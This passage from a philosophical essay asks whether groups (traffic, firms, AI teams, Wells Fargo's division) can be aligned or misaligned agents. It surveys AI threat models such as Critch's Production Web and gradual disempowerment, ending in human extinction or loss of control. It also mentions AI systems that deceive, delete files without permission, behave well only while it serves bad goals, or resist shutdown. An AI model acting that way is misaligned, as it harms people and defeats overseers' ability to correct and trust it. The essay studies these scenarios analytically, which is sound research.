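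Pettit gives the most weight to evidence of this last kind. In *How to tell if a group is an agent*, he holds that in practice only interaction with a group, direct or indirect, can establish that it is an agent. The group agents we recognize can all make contracts and commitments with others, as individual people can. On this view, watching how traffic responds to closed roads could never show that traffic is an agent. Pettit adds that people who want to build a group with the rationality an agent needs must give it an identity and integrity of its own.

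His criterion may exclude too much, since a secret organization that never deals openly with outsiders could still plan and act as one. It could also include too much if we looked only for replies, and not for whether those replies bind later behavior. Someone could set up a chatbot to answer letters in the traffic's name, but its promises would have no effect on how the cars moved.

The drivers could meet that requirement by changing how they are organized. Suppose they form an association that has cars with odd and even number plates use the narrow road on alternate days. Each driver then travels for 30 minutes one day and an hour the next, an average of 45 minutes. If members keep to the rota and an elected committee can promise the council that they will, the association might well be a group agent. Without that organization, the traffic passes only one of the four tests, which a stream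 also passes.

### Processes that don't depend on who carries them out

The AI researcher Andrew Critch applied this kind of thinking to the future of AI in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to unfold regardless of which agents carry out its steps. His introductory example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people lead at different times. Critch notes that it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member not to come.

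Critch's main example is a story called the Production Web. Companies adopt software that does the work of managers, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade ever faster with one another until they need no human input, while people receive an abundance of cheap goods. Boards and regulators can no longer tell what the companies are doing. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out. Critch then retells the story with the engineers automated before the managers, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of being bypassed. The outcome is the same in each version because competition eliminates whoever produces more slowly. He describes this pressure as a control loop that keeps the world "on track" toward faster production.

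Critch thinks we can explain such a disaster both as the combined result of many agents' choices and as the result of competitive pressure. He therefore recommends both giving every agent a strong preference against human extinction and reducing the pressure. He also thinks some of these processes are good, such as a market in which private regulators compete to control AI risks.

Critch's category includes more than agentless optimization processes. The people walking to the restaurant are acting jointly toward a goal they all hold, and they will change course together if someone tells them it is closed. The Production Web is much closer to the traffic, because nobody, or at least nobody human, has its final outcome as a goal. Critch declines to call the processes agents, but for readers who want to, he informally defines a process as an agent if its boundary cuts across the boundaries of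 the agents it runs on and it tends to keep functioning when someone interferes with one of them. This definition would count the morning traffic as an agent, since the traffic crosses the boundaries of thousands of drivers and one breakdown hardly affects it. That is a good reason to follow his advice and not use the definition.

Several readers objected that the story's real problem lies elsewhere. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why the shareholders do so badly. He argued that if a company's AI system keeps its board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board wants, the system is a plain example of misaligned AI, and the remedy is to fix it. He also thought that competition would squeeze out human values very slowly. In his example, someone who saves 95% of her income while everyone else saves 99% would lose only about half her share of the economy by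 the time it had grown ten-thousandfold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share saved, she would lose closer to a third, which supports his point. The researcher Carl Shulman added that a few leading powers account for a large share of the world's economy and an even larger share of its AI and computing industries. He argued that honest AI advisers would warn these powers' leaders of the danger, giving them every reason to make a deal.

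Critch answered with a story about two cultures that both want to preserve human values. Within one of them, a group that cares only about efficiency makes its country slightly more productive. The advantage is too small at first to cause alarm. By the time it is large, the country's leaders can no longer suppress the group, and the rival country has begun to copy it. Critch's personal estimates, which were not based on a model, were a 10% or higher chance that such a race leads to human extinction this century and about a 3% chance at most of a takeover by a single power.

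Pigou's road example helps show what each side gets right. A perfectly loyal navigation assistant would still send its driver down the narrow road, so making every assistant loyal would not shorten the hour-long journey. Critch is right that aligning each system with its own user can leave a bad process in place. But loyal assistants could also tell their drivers about the rota and help them agree to it, which is roughly what Shulman expects governments to do. The dispute is then about whether people who can see the better arrangement will manage to bind themselves to it. A sympathetic reviewer of the post also worried that Critch assumes companies always make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can object.

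### How an economy could drift away from people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that AI could deprive people of control over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. They call a system such as the economy aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want, so the word implies nothing about the system's own goals.

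They begin by explaining why the economy serves people as well as it does. A customer can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas, mostly out of self-interest, supply it to people who can pay. She can pay mainly because somebody needs her work. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and payment for labor has stayed around 60% for over a century. People also steer the economy on purpose, through strikes, boycotts and votes, but Kulveit and colleagues think its dependence on human work and spending matters more. That dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

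If AI systems come to do most work better and more cheaply, firms that replace their staff will take business from firms that refuse to. Training people makes less sense once everyone expects machines to take over their jobs, which speeds up the change. Wages shrink, so a smaller share of production responds to what ordinary people buy. Strikes lose their force. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens represented than one that depends on their labor, and companies can use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but no longer decide where the economy goes. In the severe one, they can't compete with machines for land and energy, and basic goods become unaffordable.

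The companies and states involved may themselves be group agents, but the claim is only that none of them intends the result. An opinion piece in Social Europe describes the same pattern on a smaller scale. An organization gives an AI agent more tools because it did well with a few, then lets it run for longer, then has other AI systems supervise it because people can't keep up. Each step can be sensible, but at the end people may have formal authority while being unable to understand or redirect what is happening.

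We can calculate where the drivers end up in the two-road example, but Kulveit and colleagues have no comparable proof, and the outcome they describe depends on how strong the pushes in each direction are. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their account includes plenty of feedback that makes the danger worse but none that counters it. People who expect to lose their livelihoods form movements, and others form movements against them. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they believe is coming, as when depositors ruin a sound bank by expecting it to fail, so fear of AI could cause upheaval before AI itself does. He concludes that a slide into powerlessness without serious opposition is unlikely.

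The paper addresses why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. It argues that each source of resistance depends on something else that is weakening. For example, we might use the state to protect wages, but companies that profit from replacing workers will be lobbying the state. This argument explains why resistance could fail but doesn't show that it would. Jedlička's historical cases, which he calls mainly heuristic, don't show that it would succeed either.

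*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of company through which AI agents would operate under human owners, is more optimistic about disempowerment. It argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues could accept that people will keep the vote but still doubt that it would have much effect once the state no longer needs their work.

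Another objection, raised by a reader in an online discussion of the paper, is that companies and states were never well aligned with people, who benefited from them anyway. On this view, the final step, when AI systems make the decisions and people lose out, is the familiar failure to align AI. One of the authors replied that the paper already accounts for institutions' dependence on people, because a bureaucracy can only do what human minds can think of and human staff are willing to carry out. The limit set by staff would remain if the AI systems that replace them refused harmful orders as often as people do, but not if they obeyed only whoever gives the orders, even though each system would then be doing exactly what its owner wants.

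The process might also begin before machines can replace anyone outright. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, suggests that workers will first compete with people assisted by AI. If the assisted teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well than unassisted work, the drift could start while people still hold every job. The study offers this as a possible link to the larger scenario and does not show that it is happening.

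A toll worked on Pigou's roads because the council that set it had no journey of its own to shorten and no rival council to compete with. A government that taxes or limits automation is in a weaker position, because it depends on revenue from the companies it restrains and competes with other governments. In Critch's third version of the Production Web, countries with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind. But Critch also cites policy research which finds that competing industries have raced to the top and to the middle on safety standards, as well as to the bottom.

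## Whether alignment needs an agent and can hold by degree

Kulveit and colleagues can call an economy misaligned without ascribing any goal to it. Someone who calls a kettle company misaligned usually means more, for instance that it puts sales ahead of safety. In this stronger sense a group can be misaligned only if it has goals, which suggests an argument about how definite such a verdict can be:

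1. To be misaligned is to pursue goals that conflict with a standard.
2. Only agents pursue goals.
3. Groups are agents by degree.
4. A verdict that a group is misaligned is therefore at most as definite as the group's agency.

To call a group misaligned is to say that it pursues goals and that these goals conflict with the standard. The combined claim can't be more clearly true than either of its parts. If there is no clear answer to whether a reading circle is an agent, it can't be clearly true that the circle is an agent with bad goals. Nor can it be clearly true that the circle is aligned, since that also ascribes goals to it. So a low degree of agency doesn't indicate that a group is safe.

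### Conduct without a goal behind it

Many people who work on AI use the word "alignment" without referring to goals. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports that recent working definitions from OpenAI and from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, count unauthorized, deceptive or otherwise unintended behavior as misalignment, even if it does no harm. By such a definition, an AI agent that deletes files without permission is misaligned, whatever its goals. Shen and colleagues also judge conduct when they score proposals against a published constitution.

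*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* distinguishes three ideals that researchers call alignment. Under "task reliability", a system is aligned if it does what its users or developers want. Under "social judiciousness", it is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Under "takeover avoidance", it is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. Only takeover avoidance is mainly about what the system is trying to bring about, so it is the only one close to the definition in the four-step argument.

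These ideals can conflict. Making a language model state fewer falsehoods may reduce misinformation, but it may also worry someone who fears a takeover, because a better-informed system could scheme more effectively. A definition of alignment based on conduct leaves out that concern.

A definition based on conduct also needs a standard that people set in advance. Großmann points out that if we work out what was intended only after something has gone wrong, we can call almost any harm "unintended". He imagines an AI system inventing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Given what people knew and wanted then, the invention would have been aligned. If transformers later did severe damage to society, the system would count as misaligned in retrospect under a purely outcome-based definition. Similarly, suppose the kettle company uses a glue that everyone believes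 is safe, and researchers link it to an illness twenty years later. The result is bad, but the company's conduct met the standard of its time. Conversely, a company can break its safety rules for years without hurting anyone.

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) suggest a way to reconnect goals and conduct. They argue that an agent's fully specified goals determine its actions in a given environment, apart from ties, and that we can infer the goals from the actions. But several goals often fit the same actions. Suppose a company has recalled every faulty product for ten years, and an inspector visited its factory every month during that time. The company may care about safety, or it may care about satisfying the inspector. Either goal would explain this record, but they would lead to different behavior once the visits stop.

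*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same problem for AI. Good behavior becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems grow more capable, because a system with bad goals may behave well when doing so serves those goals. This is the best reason to keep a notion of misaligned goals. It doesn't show that every verdict of misalignment must be about goals, so the four-step argument applies to only some verdicts.

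### Steering and pursuing

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, and a market can move the price of grain toward the level where supply equals demand. Both seem to pursue a goal, so if the market isn't an agent, it looks like a counterexample to the claim that only agents pursue goals.

Whether alignment needs an agent depends on what we mean by "pursue". Korinek and Balwit call anything that interacts with its environment an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. Anything we can usefully describe as having a goal is then an agent, which leaves almost no room for a counterexample to the claim that alignment needs one. Even morning traffic may count as an agent, because modelling it as one saves a great deal of calculation. On List's definition, an agent needs a motivational state that guides what it does, and traffic does not have one.

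Either meaning works, but people sometimes switch between them. Suppose an analyst shows that the trade in old ships reliably sends them to the yards with the weakest safety rules. If she then says that the trade is misaligned because it wants cheap labor more than it wants workers to survive, she has ascribed a goal to it, when her evidence shows only that it steers. She may also look for the wrong remedy, such as persuading or replacing whoever holds the goal, when nobody holds it.

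She could use the weaker meaning throughout. A stream that floods a field would then be pursuing low ground, and would be misaligned with the farmer's interests. This usage is consistent, but "misaligned" would then mean little more than "bad for the farmer".

### Four ways to be partly an agent

List holds that a system either satisfies his three conditions for agency or doesn't. Since he treats successful interpretation only as evidence of agency, weak evidence doesn't make a group half an agent. Agents can still differ greatly in sophistication. A mouse has a simpler mind than a person, but it is definite that the mouse wants the cheese. *Five elements of group agency* can also be read this way. On this reading, a club that acts flexibly but can't make or honor a commitment isn't a group agent, because it lacks something Pettit says a group agent must have.

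Korinek and Balwit, by contrast, see no specific threshold at which a simple mechanical structure becomes an agent as we turn it step by step into a more intelligent robot. It just becomes more useful to describe it by its goals. Whether we treat a robot as an agent can also depend on the setting, since we may see it as an agent while it is working and as a piece of metal when we recycle it.

A company can grow in the same gradual way. Suppose three friends who repair kettles in a garage hire a bookkeeper, write down some rules, and eventually elect a board. It would be strange to name the day on which the business acquired beliefs. But this doesn't refute List, because a minimum can be vague. Plenty of men are clearly bald, even though no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest.

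The larger difficulty is that "partly an agent" can mean at least four things:

| What someone may mean | Example | What happens to the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The group is a simple agent | A fund that only tracks one target | It can be fully definite |
| The group acts as one agent only in some circumstances | A firm that follows one plan until two departments want the same money | It can be definite, but only for those circumstances |
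| We don't know whether the group is an agent | A secretive organization whose records we haven't seen | It is uncertain until we learn more |
| The group is a borderline case | The garage business halfway through its growth | It may stay indefinite however much we learn |

The conclusion of the four-step argument follows directly only for borderline cases. A similar limit applies to our confidence about a group we know too little about, since we can't be more confident that it has bad goals than that it has goals at all. No such limit applies to the other two kinds of case. If a firm acts as one agent only in some circumstances, we should say which ones rather than weaken the verdict everywhere. For example, the actor and the critic together pursue the reward until someone rigs the critic's predictions.

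Anyone who assigns a number to agency, as Jørgensen and colleagues might seem to do with their simulated countries, therefore has to say which of these the number measures.

### Four rules for giving a verdict

People who draw different lessons from this will judge groups by different rules. Here is how four of these rules would apply to a kettle company that knowingly sells faulty kettles, an AI consultancy whose proposals break its models' constitution, and drivers who all crowd onto a narrow road.

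| Rule | Kettle company | AI consultancy | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a minimum of agency | Misaligned | Depends on where we set the minimum | Neither aligned nor misaligned |
| Let the strength follow the agency | Strong verdict | Weaker verdict | Almost no verdict |
| Relate the verdict to a description | Misaligned as one firm; the directors may differ | Misaligned as one team; the members may differ | Misaligned if described as a planner who wants short journeys |
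| Judge conduct alone | Misaligned with safety law | Misaligned with the constitution | Misaligned with a target for journey times, if someone has set one |

The best case for requiring a minimum degree of agency is that it stops us from blaming things just because we want something to blame. List similarly thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that an entity can bear responsibility merely to fill a gap where nobody else does. A hurricane doesn't become responsible for the damage it causes because no person is. A yes-or-no answer also suits a court, which has to decide whether a company is a proper defendant.

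Knowing which thing is the agent can also matter for safety. *How to Count AIs* notes that whether an AI agent resists being shut down depends partly on whether the thing being switched off is the one that has the goals. If a goal belongs to a team as a whole, an engineer may meet no resistance when she switches off one member, because the others can replace it and carry on. If she took that member for the agent, she would wrongly think she had stopped the agent.

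A minimum is a problem for groups close to it, because a trivial change in a group's rules could turn "neither" into "misaligned". A minimum could also reward evasion. A developer might dissolve each AI team after a single assignment, so that no team lasts long enough to make commitments, and then argue that the teams behind the bad proposals could not be misaligned.

Making the verdict stronger as the group's agency increases avoids that sudden jump, and this is the rule the four-step argument supports. It suits a developer who has some evidence that her team acts as a single agent and doesn't want to wait for proof before she looks into its goals. But listeners may mistake a weak verdict for a mild problem. The narrow road delays its users by an average of 15 minutes every morning, however little agency the traffic has. The rule also makes a verdict stronger whenever a group becomes better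 organized, even if the group treats people the same as before.

The case for judging conduct alone is practical. A regulator can check a company's sales against safety law today, even though philosophers may disagree about the company's goals for a long time. The same test applies to one model, a team of models or a firm, as long as each has rules to follow. It is harder to apply to markets, because nobody gives a market rules to follow.

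This rule's weakness, as the inspector's visits showed, is that we may not be able to predict from past conduct what a group will do when its situation changes. A regulator could use conduct to decide whether to stop the sales and still need evidence about the company's goals to decide whether to trust it afterwards.

### The automated firm

An advantage of tying each verdict to a description is that the person who gives the verdict must say where she drew the group's boundary and what kind of agent, if any, she took the group to be. Jonas Hallgren's example of a firm that AI agents run without any people is a good test of how much this helps.

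Hallgren concludes that one firm can be both aligned and misaligned, because people who describe it differently can reach different verdicts. An economist might describe the firm as a participant in a market, and it looks aligned because it obeys the regulations, responds to prices and makes money for its shareholders. A decision theorist might describe it as a utility maximizer and find that it does just what its stated objective requires. But someone who studies cooperation between AI systems may find that the firm fuels a race that leaves everybody worse off. Someone who thinks of it as a living system may find it so efficient that it has no reserves and would collapse after one bad shock.

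The standard changes along with the description. The economist asks about the law and the shareholders, the student of cooperation asks about everyone the race affects, and the biologist asks whether the firm will survive. All four findings could be true of one firm under one description, just as a woman can be both a loyal employee and a reckless driver. Most of the apparent conflict disappears once we specify the standard used for each verdict.

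To see whether the description matters by itself, we have to keep the standard fixed. Suppose the standard is that the firm must not mislead its customers. The firm gives bigger budgets to sales agents that sell more, and some of those agents start to exaggerate. If we describe the firm as an internal market, it has no goal of its own, and the fault lies in the agents and the budget rule. If we describe it as a single agent, it values sales above honesty. The two descriptions lead to different verdicts about the firm's goals, even though the facts and the standard are the same.

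Although a verdict is relative to a description, some descriptions are better than others, and we can test these against each other. The firm's owners could change the budget rule so that it no longer rewards exaggeration. If customers then get honest answers, describing the firm as an internal market explained the problem well enough. If a planning agent instead rewrites the product pages to mislead customers in another way, and does so again after the next reform, then the single-agent description predicted something that the internal-market description didn't.

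The verdict on conduct is the same under both descriptions, because the firm gave customers false statements either way. The verdict could change if the sales agents worked for an outside contractor. We would then have to decide whose statements they were, which depends on where the firm's boundary lies.

### Why one score misleads

A company that runs hundreds of AI teams may want one number for each, so that it knows which to inspect first. It could rate each team's agency from 0 to 1, rate the conflict between the team's goals and the standard in the same way, and multiply. Suppose two purchasing teams get these invented ratings:

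| | Agency | Goal conflict | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Team B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

Team A works almost as one agent and mostly wants what the company wants, but it cares slightly too much about low prices. The company should change the team's goal, for instance by giving more weight to the safety of the parts. Team A is organized well enough that this should change what it orders.

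Team B hardly acts as one agent. Its members hoard stock, hide shortages from each other and order the same parts twice. To the extent that the team pursues any goal, it is the opposite of what the company wants. A new mission statement would do little, because no shared goal controls the orders. The company has to change the team's structure, such as who sees the stock records and who approves a purchase.

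The score can also hide the danger of making repairs in the wrong order. If the company improves Team B's coordination until its agency reaches 0.9 and leaves the conflict at 0.9, the score rises to 0.81, because the team is now good at pursuing the wrong thing. Taking the smaller of the two ratings instead of multiplying them wouldn't help, since both teams would score 0.2. Any single number leaves out information the company needs to choose a remedy.

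A measurement of real AI systems has a similar structure and avoids this problem by reporting the parts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how much of a model's error is consistent and how much is random. They use a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right order is 100 kettle handles. One model orders 110 every time, so its bias is 10, its variance is 0, and its average squared error is 100. Another orders 90 half the time and 110 the other half, so its bias is 0, but its variance and average squared error are both 100. Averaging the answers from many runs would correct the second model but not the first. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

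Hägele and colleagues repeatedly gave the same questions to 2025 models that included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that was random. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest was noisy. They conclude that failures of capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

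They also report a survey in which separate groups of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organizations, some for intelligence and others for coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent, and this also held among organizations. The survey records impressions, so it is weak evidence about how organizations behave.

Neither bias nor variance measures agency. A kitchen scale that always reads ten grams too high has bias and no variance, yet it has no goal. Bias also exists only relative to a target, so someone has to choose the right answer before calculating it. The experiments tested individual models, so we can't infer from them which kind of failure a badly organized team would show. The practice of separating consistent errors from scattered ones before choosing a repair does carry over to groups.

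### Whose interests set the standard

Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two standards differ mainly in how they treat externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who haven't agreed to them.

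Their examples include a man called Mark, who builds a system that recommends posts on a social network and tells it to maximize engagement. The system also increases political polarization, and it behaves the same way in both versions of the story. In the first, Mark is dismayed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal and got something he didn't want. This is a failure of direct alignment. In the second, he learns about the polarization and carries on. The system now does what its operator wants, and this is a failure of social alignment.

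The automated firm may be directly aligned with its shareholders but socially misaligned because of the race it fuels. If the shareholders also wanted to avoid the race, the firm would be misaligned both directly and socially.

A socially aligned system may still harm some people. Korinek and Balwit allow that an AI system that displaces some workers may be worth having if it creates enough value and society would choose that balance. They discuss judging outcomes by everyone's total welfare or by the welfare of the worst-off person alone, and these methods can rank the same two outcomes differently. Making the choice as a society raises a problem like the one the kettle company's board faced. Condorcet found in the eighteenth century that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no method of combining preferences avoids such problems in general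 unless it lets one person dictate the result.

Korinek and Balwit respond by weakening the requirement. Members of a society may agree that A is better than both B and C but disagree about how B compares with C. A system then violates social alignment if it chooses B or C when A is available. If A isn't available, social preferences don't determine which of the others it should choose. The four-step argument therefore has an unstated limit. Even when a group is clearly an agent, whether it is aligned can be indeterminate because the standard for alignment is incomplete.

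The gaps tend to grow with the size of the society, because larger groups agree on less. Suppose a corporation improves its AI system and takes customers from a competitor. The system serves the corporation's own workers, shareholders and suppliers, so Korinek and Balwit call it socially aligned at that level. It harms the competitor, but it can still be aligned at the national level if the country accepts lawful competition. Worldwide, they expect near-universal agreement on only a few points, such as avoiding human extinction.

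Society usually enforces its standard through the operator, who has to obey the law and make the AI system obey her. Korinek and Balwit note that this works only if she respects society's norms and controls her system. They therefore recommend imposing some norms on AI systems directly. Großmann argues that alignment at one level doesn't guarantee alignment at the next, so with a team we also have to ask whether a norm applies to each member or to the whole.

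Suppose a law forbids AI sales agents from making false statements, and a customer asks the automated firm whether its kettles are safe. One agent replies that the handles passed a factory test, another that complaints have fallen, and a third that the firm has developed a stronger glue. These statements are all true, but the test was of last year's design, sales have fallen faster than complaints, and this kettle doesn't use the new glue. Every agent has obeyed the law and the customer has still been misled, so a law against misleading customers would have to apply to the firm.

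## Corporations as aligned or misaligned agents

A law against misleading customers can apply to a whole firm even if nobody knows the firm's goals, but judging those goals to be bad requires finding out what they are. One candidate is the purpose in the firm's charter or mission statement. Another is whatever its board has decided, since on French's account a company's procedures turn the acts of individuals into acts of the company. A third is the goal that best explains what the firm rewards and what it does when two aims conflict.

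A company's charter, its board's decisions and its incentives can point to different goals. Suppose a kettle company's charter says that it exists to make safe kettles, its board has voted for slow growth and strict testing, and its managers get a bonus for every kettle they ship in December. If untested kettles go out every December, the bonuses predict the company's behavior better than the charter or the vote does. That doesn't show that the company's real goal is volume, because the board may not know about the untested kettles. We would learn more by telling the board. If it finds reasons to keep the bonuses, the company's goal is volume, but if it changes them, the vote was the better guide to that goal.

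Few companies leave good enough records for such a test. The American bank Wells Fargo did, because prosecutors, regulators and its own directors investigated how its employees came to open millions of accounts that customers had not asked for.

### How Wells Fargo came to open the accounts

The fullest account is the statement of facts that Wells Fargo admitted in its 2020 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Department of Justice, which agreed not to bring charges if the bank kept certain conditions for three years. From 1998 the bank relied more and more on "cross-selling", or selling further products to existing customers. It published a cross-sell metric, the number of accounts and products per household, and presented its growth to investors as proof that the strategy worked. It also promised to sell people only what they needed, stating in 2012 that "We start with what the customer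 needs".

The leaders of Wells Fargo's Community Bank, the division that ran the branches and brought in more than half of the company's revenue, raised its sales plans nearly every year until 2013. According to the company's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by a committee of four independent directors, people called these "50/50 plans" because the leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. Managers ranked employees against one another, and many employees believed they would lose their jobs if they fell short.

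Thousands of employees cheated by forging signatures, opening accounts without permission and creating PINs for debit cards that customers didn't know they had. Some new accounts counted as sales only once they held money, so employees moved the customer's own money into them, which people at the bank called "simulated funding". Some employees also replaced customers' phone numbers and email addresses with false ones so that the bank's satisfaction surveys could not reach them.

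The fraud made later targets harder to meet honestly. Suppose a branch sells 1,000 products, of which 100 are fake, and its target for the next year is 10% higher, or 1,100. The branch would have to increase its 900 honest sales by 22% to reach that target without cheating. The division's leaders rarely allowed for this when they set the goals.

Nobody knows exactly how many Wells Fargo accounts were fake. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's consent order (CFPB 2016) cites the bank's estimate that customers may not have authorized 1,534,280 deposit accounts opened between May 2011 and July 2015. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million* adds roughly 565,000 credit card accounts. A year later, Wells Fargo (2017) raised the total to about 3.5 million for January 2009 to September 2016. The bank looked for suspicious patterns of use, so this figure probably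 includes some accounts that customers had agreed to. It also excludes accounts opened before 2009, although the cheating began by 2002.

In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $100 million to the CFPB, $35 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), its main regulator, and $50 million to Los Angeles. In 2020 it paid another $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. That included a $500 million civil penalty to be distributed to investors, according to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*.

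### What the managers and the board knew

The division's senior leaders knew about the cheating from 2002, when the bank fired a group of employees at a branch in Fort Collins, Colorado. In 2004 an internal investigator called the problem a "growing plague", and in 2005 another wrote that it was "spiraling out of control". By 2012 some regional executives were regularly telling the division's head that the targets were too high. That October the division's risk officer asked a colleague why she was preparing a plan "that we know isn't attainable". The colleague replied that she was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric".

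The board knew much less. According to the Wells Fargo directors, managers first named sales practices as a noteworthy risk in February 2014, after newspaper articles about branches in Los Angeles. In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked how many people the division had dismissed in total, but the presentation it received mentioned 230 dismissals and left out the total. A year later another committee received accurate figures for 2014 (1,327) and 2015 (960). The board learned only from the September 2016 settlements that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people since 2011.

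This account suits the board because it presents the directors as victims of their managers. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) calls the investigation only nominally independent and notes that a firm that advises shareholders had recommended voting against all four directors who led it. The facts the bank admitted in 2020 also include managers misleading the board. But the prosecutors credited the directors' investigation with substantially assisting their own, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

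### A bad goal or a broken structure

The simplest explanation is that Wells Fargo wanted more accounts per household and cared less about how it got them. This goal explains choices that a desire for profit doesn't. Only about 85,000 of the 1.5 million suspect deposit accounts incurred fees, and those fees came to about $2 million, which is trivial for such a large bank. But every account raised the number of accounts per household while it was open.

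The bank's treatment of the metric is stronger evidence of what the company wanted. During 2013 the metric rose by 0.11 products per household. Of that, 0.04 came from adding a type of money transfer account to the count without telling investors, and the rest came from products that nobody had used for at least a year. The bank still announced a record. Later the division developed a second metric that counted only products in use, but didn't publish it, partly because its leaders feared that investors would ask about past sales practices. A company that mainly wanted satisfied customers would have had good reason to prefer the second metric.

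The goal also persisted when employees were replaced. The bank dismissed thousands of employees, almost all from the branches, and others went on cheating. Customers put money into about 90% of new checking and savings accounts in 2005, but this share fell below 80% in 2012 as the targets became harder to meet. After the division slowed the growth of the targets and tightened its controls, the share rose above 95% by 2016. Since both changed at about the same time, we can't tell how much each contributed.

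Yet much of the evidence suggests that the bank as a whole had no settled goal in this matter. Its motto for managers was "run it like you own it". Risk managers answered mainly to the heads of the businesses whose risks they were assessing. The personnel department held records of the misconduct but had no way to combine them, and the lawyers dealt with one lawsuit at a time. OCC (2016) found that the auditors had not taken an "enterprise-wide view" of sales practices. *Corporate Criminal Minds* objects that French's model rests on "naive understandings" of how complex companies work. That general objection applies here, because anyone who read Wells Fargo's organization chart would have expected the board to receive information that never reached it.

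The employees were also deceiving their own company. The false phone numbers kept its surveys from reaching customers, and simulated funding let fake accounts pass its check that accounts were real. Nobody would have needed to hide the fake accounts from the bank if the bank as a whole had wanted them.

The two explanations mostly fit together once we separate the Community Bank division from Wells Fargo as a whole. The division's leaders had accurate information, kept the sales model when their own staff proposed alternatives, and misled people who might have stopped them. This is good evidence that the division was a group that represented its situation and pursued a goal. The goal doesn't seem to have belonged only to the division's head, as an eliminativist might argue, because the emphasis on sales growth began in 1998, years before she took over, and her colleague's email suggests that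 the published metric had left her little room to change course. The whole bank could act as one agent when it signed a contract or settled a case, but it did not combine what its parts knew about sales practices. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the Community Bank wanted more accounts and tolerated fraud to get them, but not the claim that Wells Fargo wanted fraud.

### Nine verdicts on one bank

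The choice of rule and standard now matters, since the division and the bank can get different verdicts.

| Standard | Require a minimum of agency | Let the strength follow the agency | Judge conduct alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' interests | Division misaligned; no verdict on the whole bank's goals | Strong for the division, weaker for the bank | Misaligned: unwanted accounts, wrongful fees, damaged credit ratings |
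| The law | Division misaligned, because it ranked growth above obeying the law; no verdict on the whole bank's goals | Strong for the division, weaker for the bank | Misaligned: false records and identity theft |
| Shareholders' interests | Division probably misaligned; no verdict on the whole bank's goals | Moderate for the division, weak for the bank | Misaligned: misleading statements about the metric |

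The conduct column is the easiest to fill in, because Wells Fargo admitted the facts. It is also the only column with a definite verdict on the whole bank, so a regulator who wants to fine the bank has good reason to use it.

It is less clear whether the division's goals were aligned with those of shareholders. Shareholders wanted growth too, and for years the division seemed to deliver it, so their goals overlapped until the fraud came out. But shareholders also wanted the truth about the metric and a business that would last. When the scale of the cheating became public in 2016, three sharp falls in the share price cut the company's market value by about $7.8 billion.

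### What a company knows

Each of the bank's departments knew part of the truth about the accounts, but it is hard to say whether the bank itself knew all of it. Such questions often arise in criminal law because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. *Corporations Under Criminal Law* (2022) describes a centuries-old skeptical objection that a company has no mind apart from its people and so can't have a guilty one. American courts usually avoid the problem through *respondeat superior*, a doctrine that makes a company liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work. The doctrine doesn't help a prosecutor if no single employee knew enough to be guilty.

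*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the federal appeals court for the First Circuit, concerned a bank that had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer named James McDonough gave a teller between two and four checks, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports until after it received a grand jury subpoena. Unlike the ferry company, the bank was convicted even though the jury acquitted every individual tried with it, namely McDonough and two former head tellers. The appeals court upheld the bank's conviction on 31 counts.

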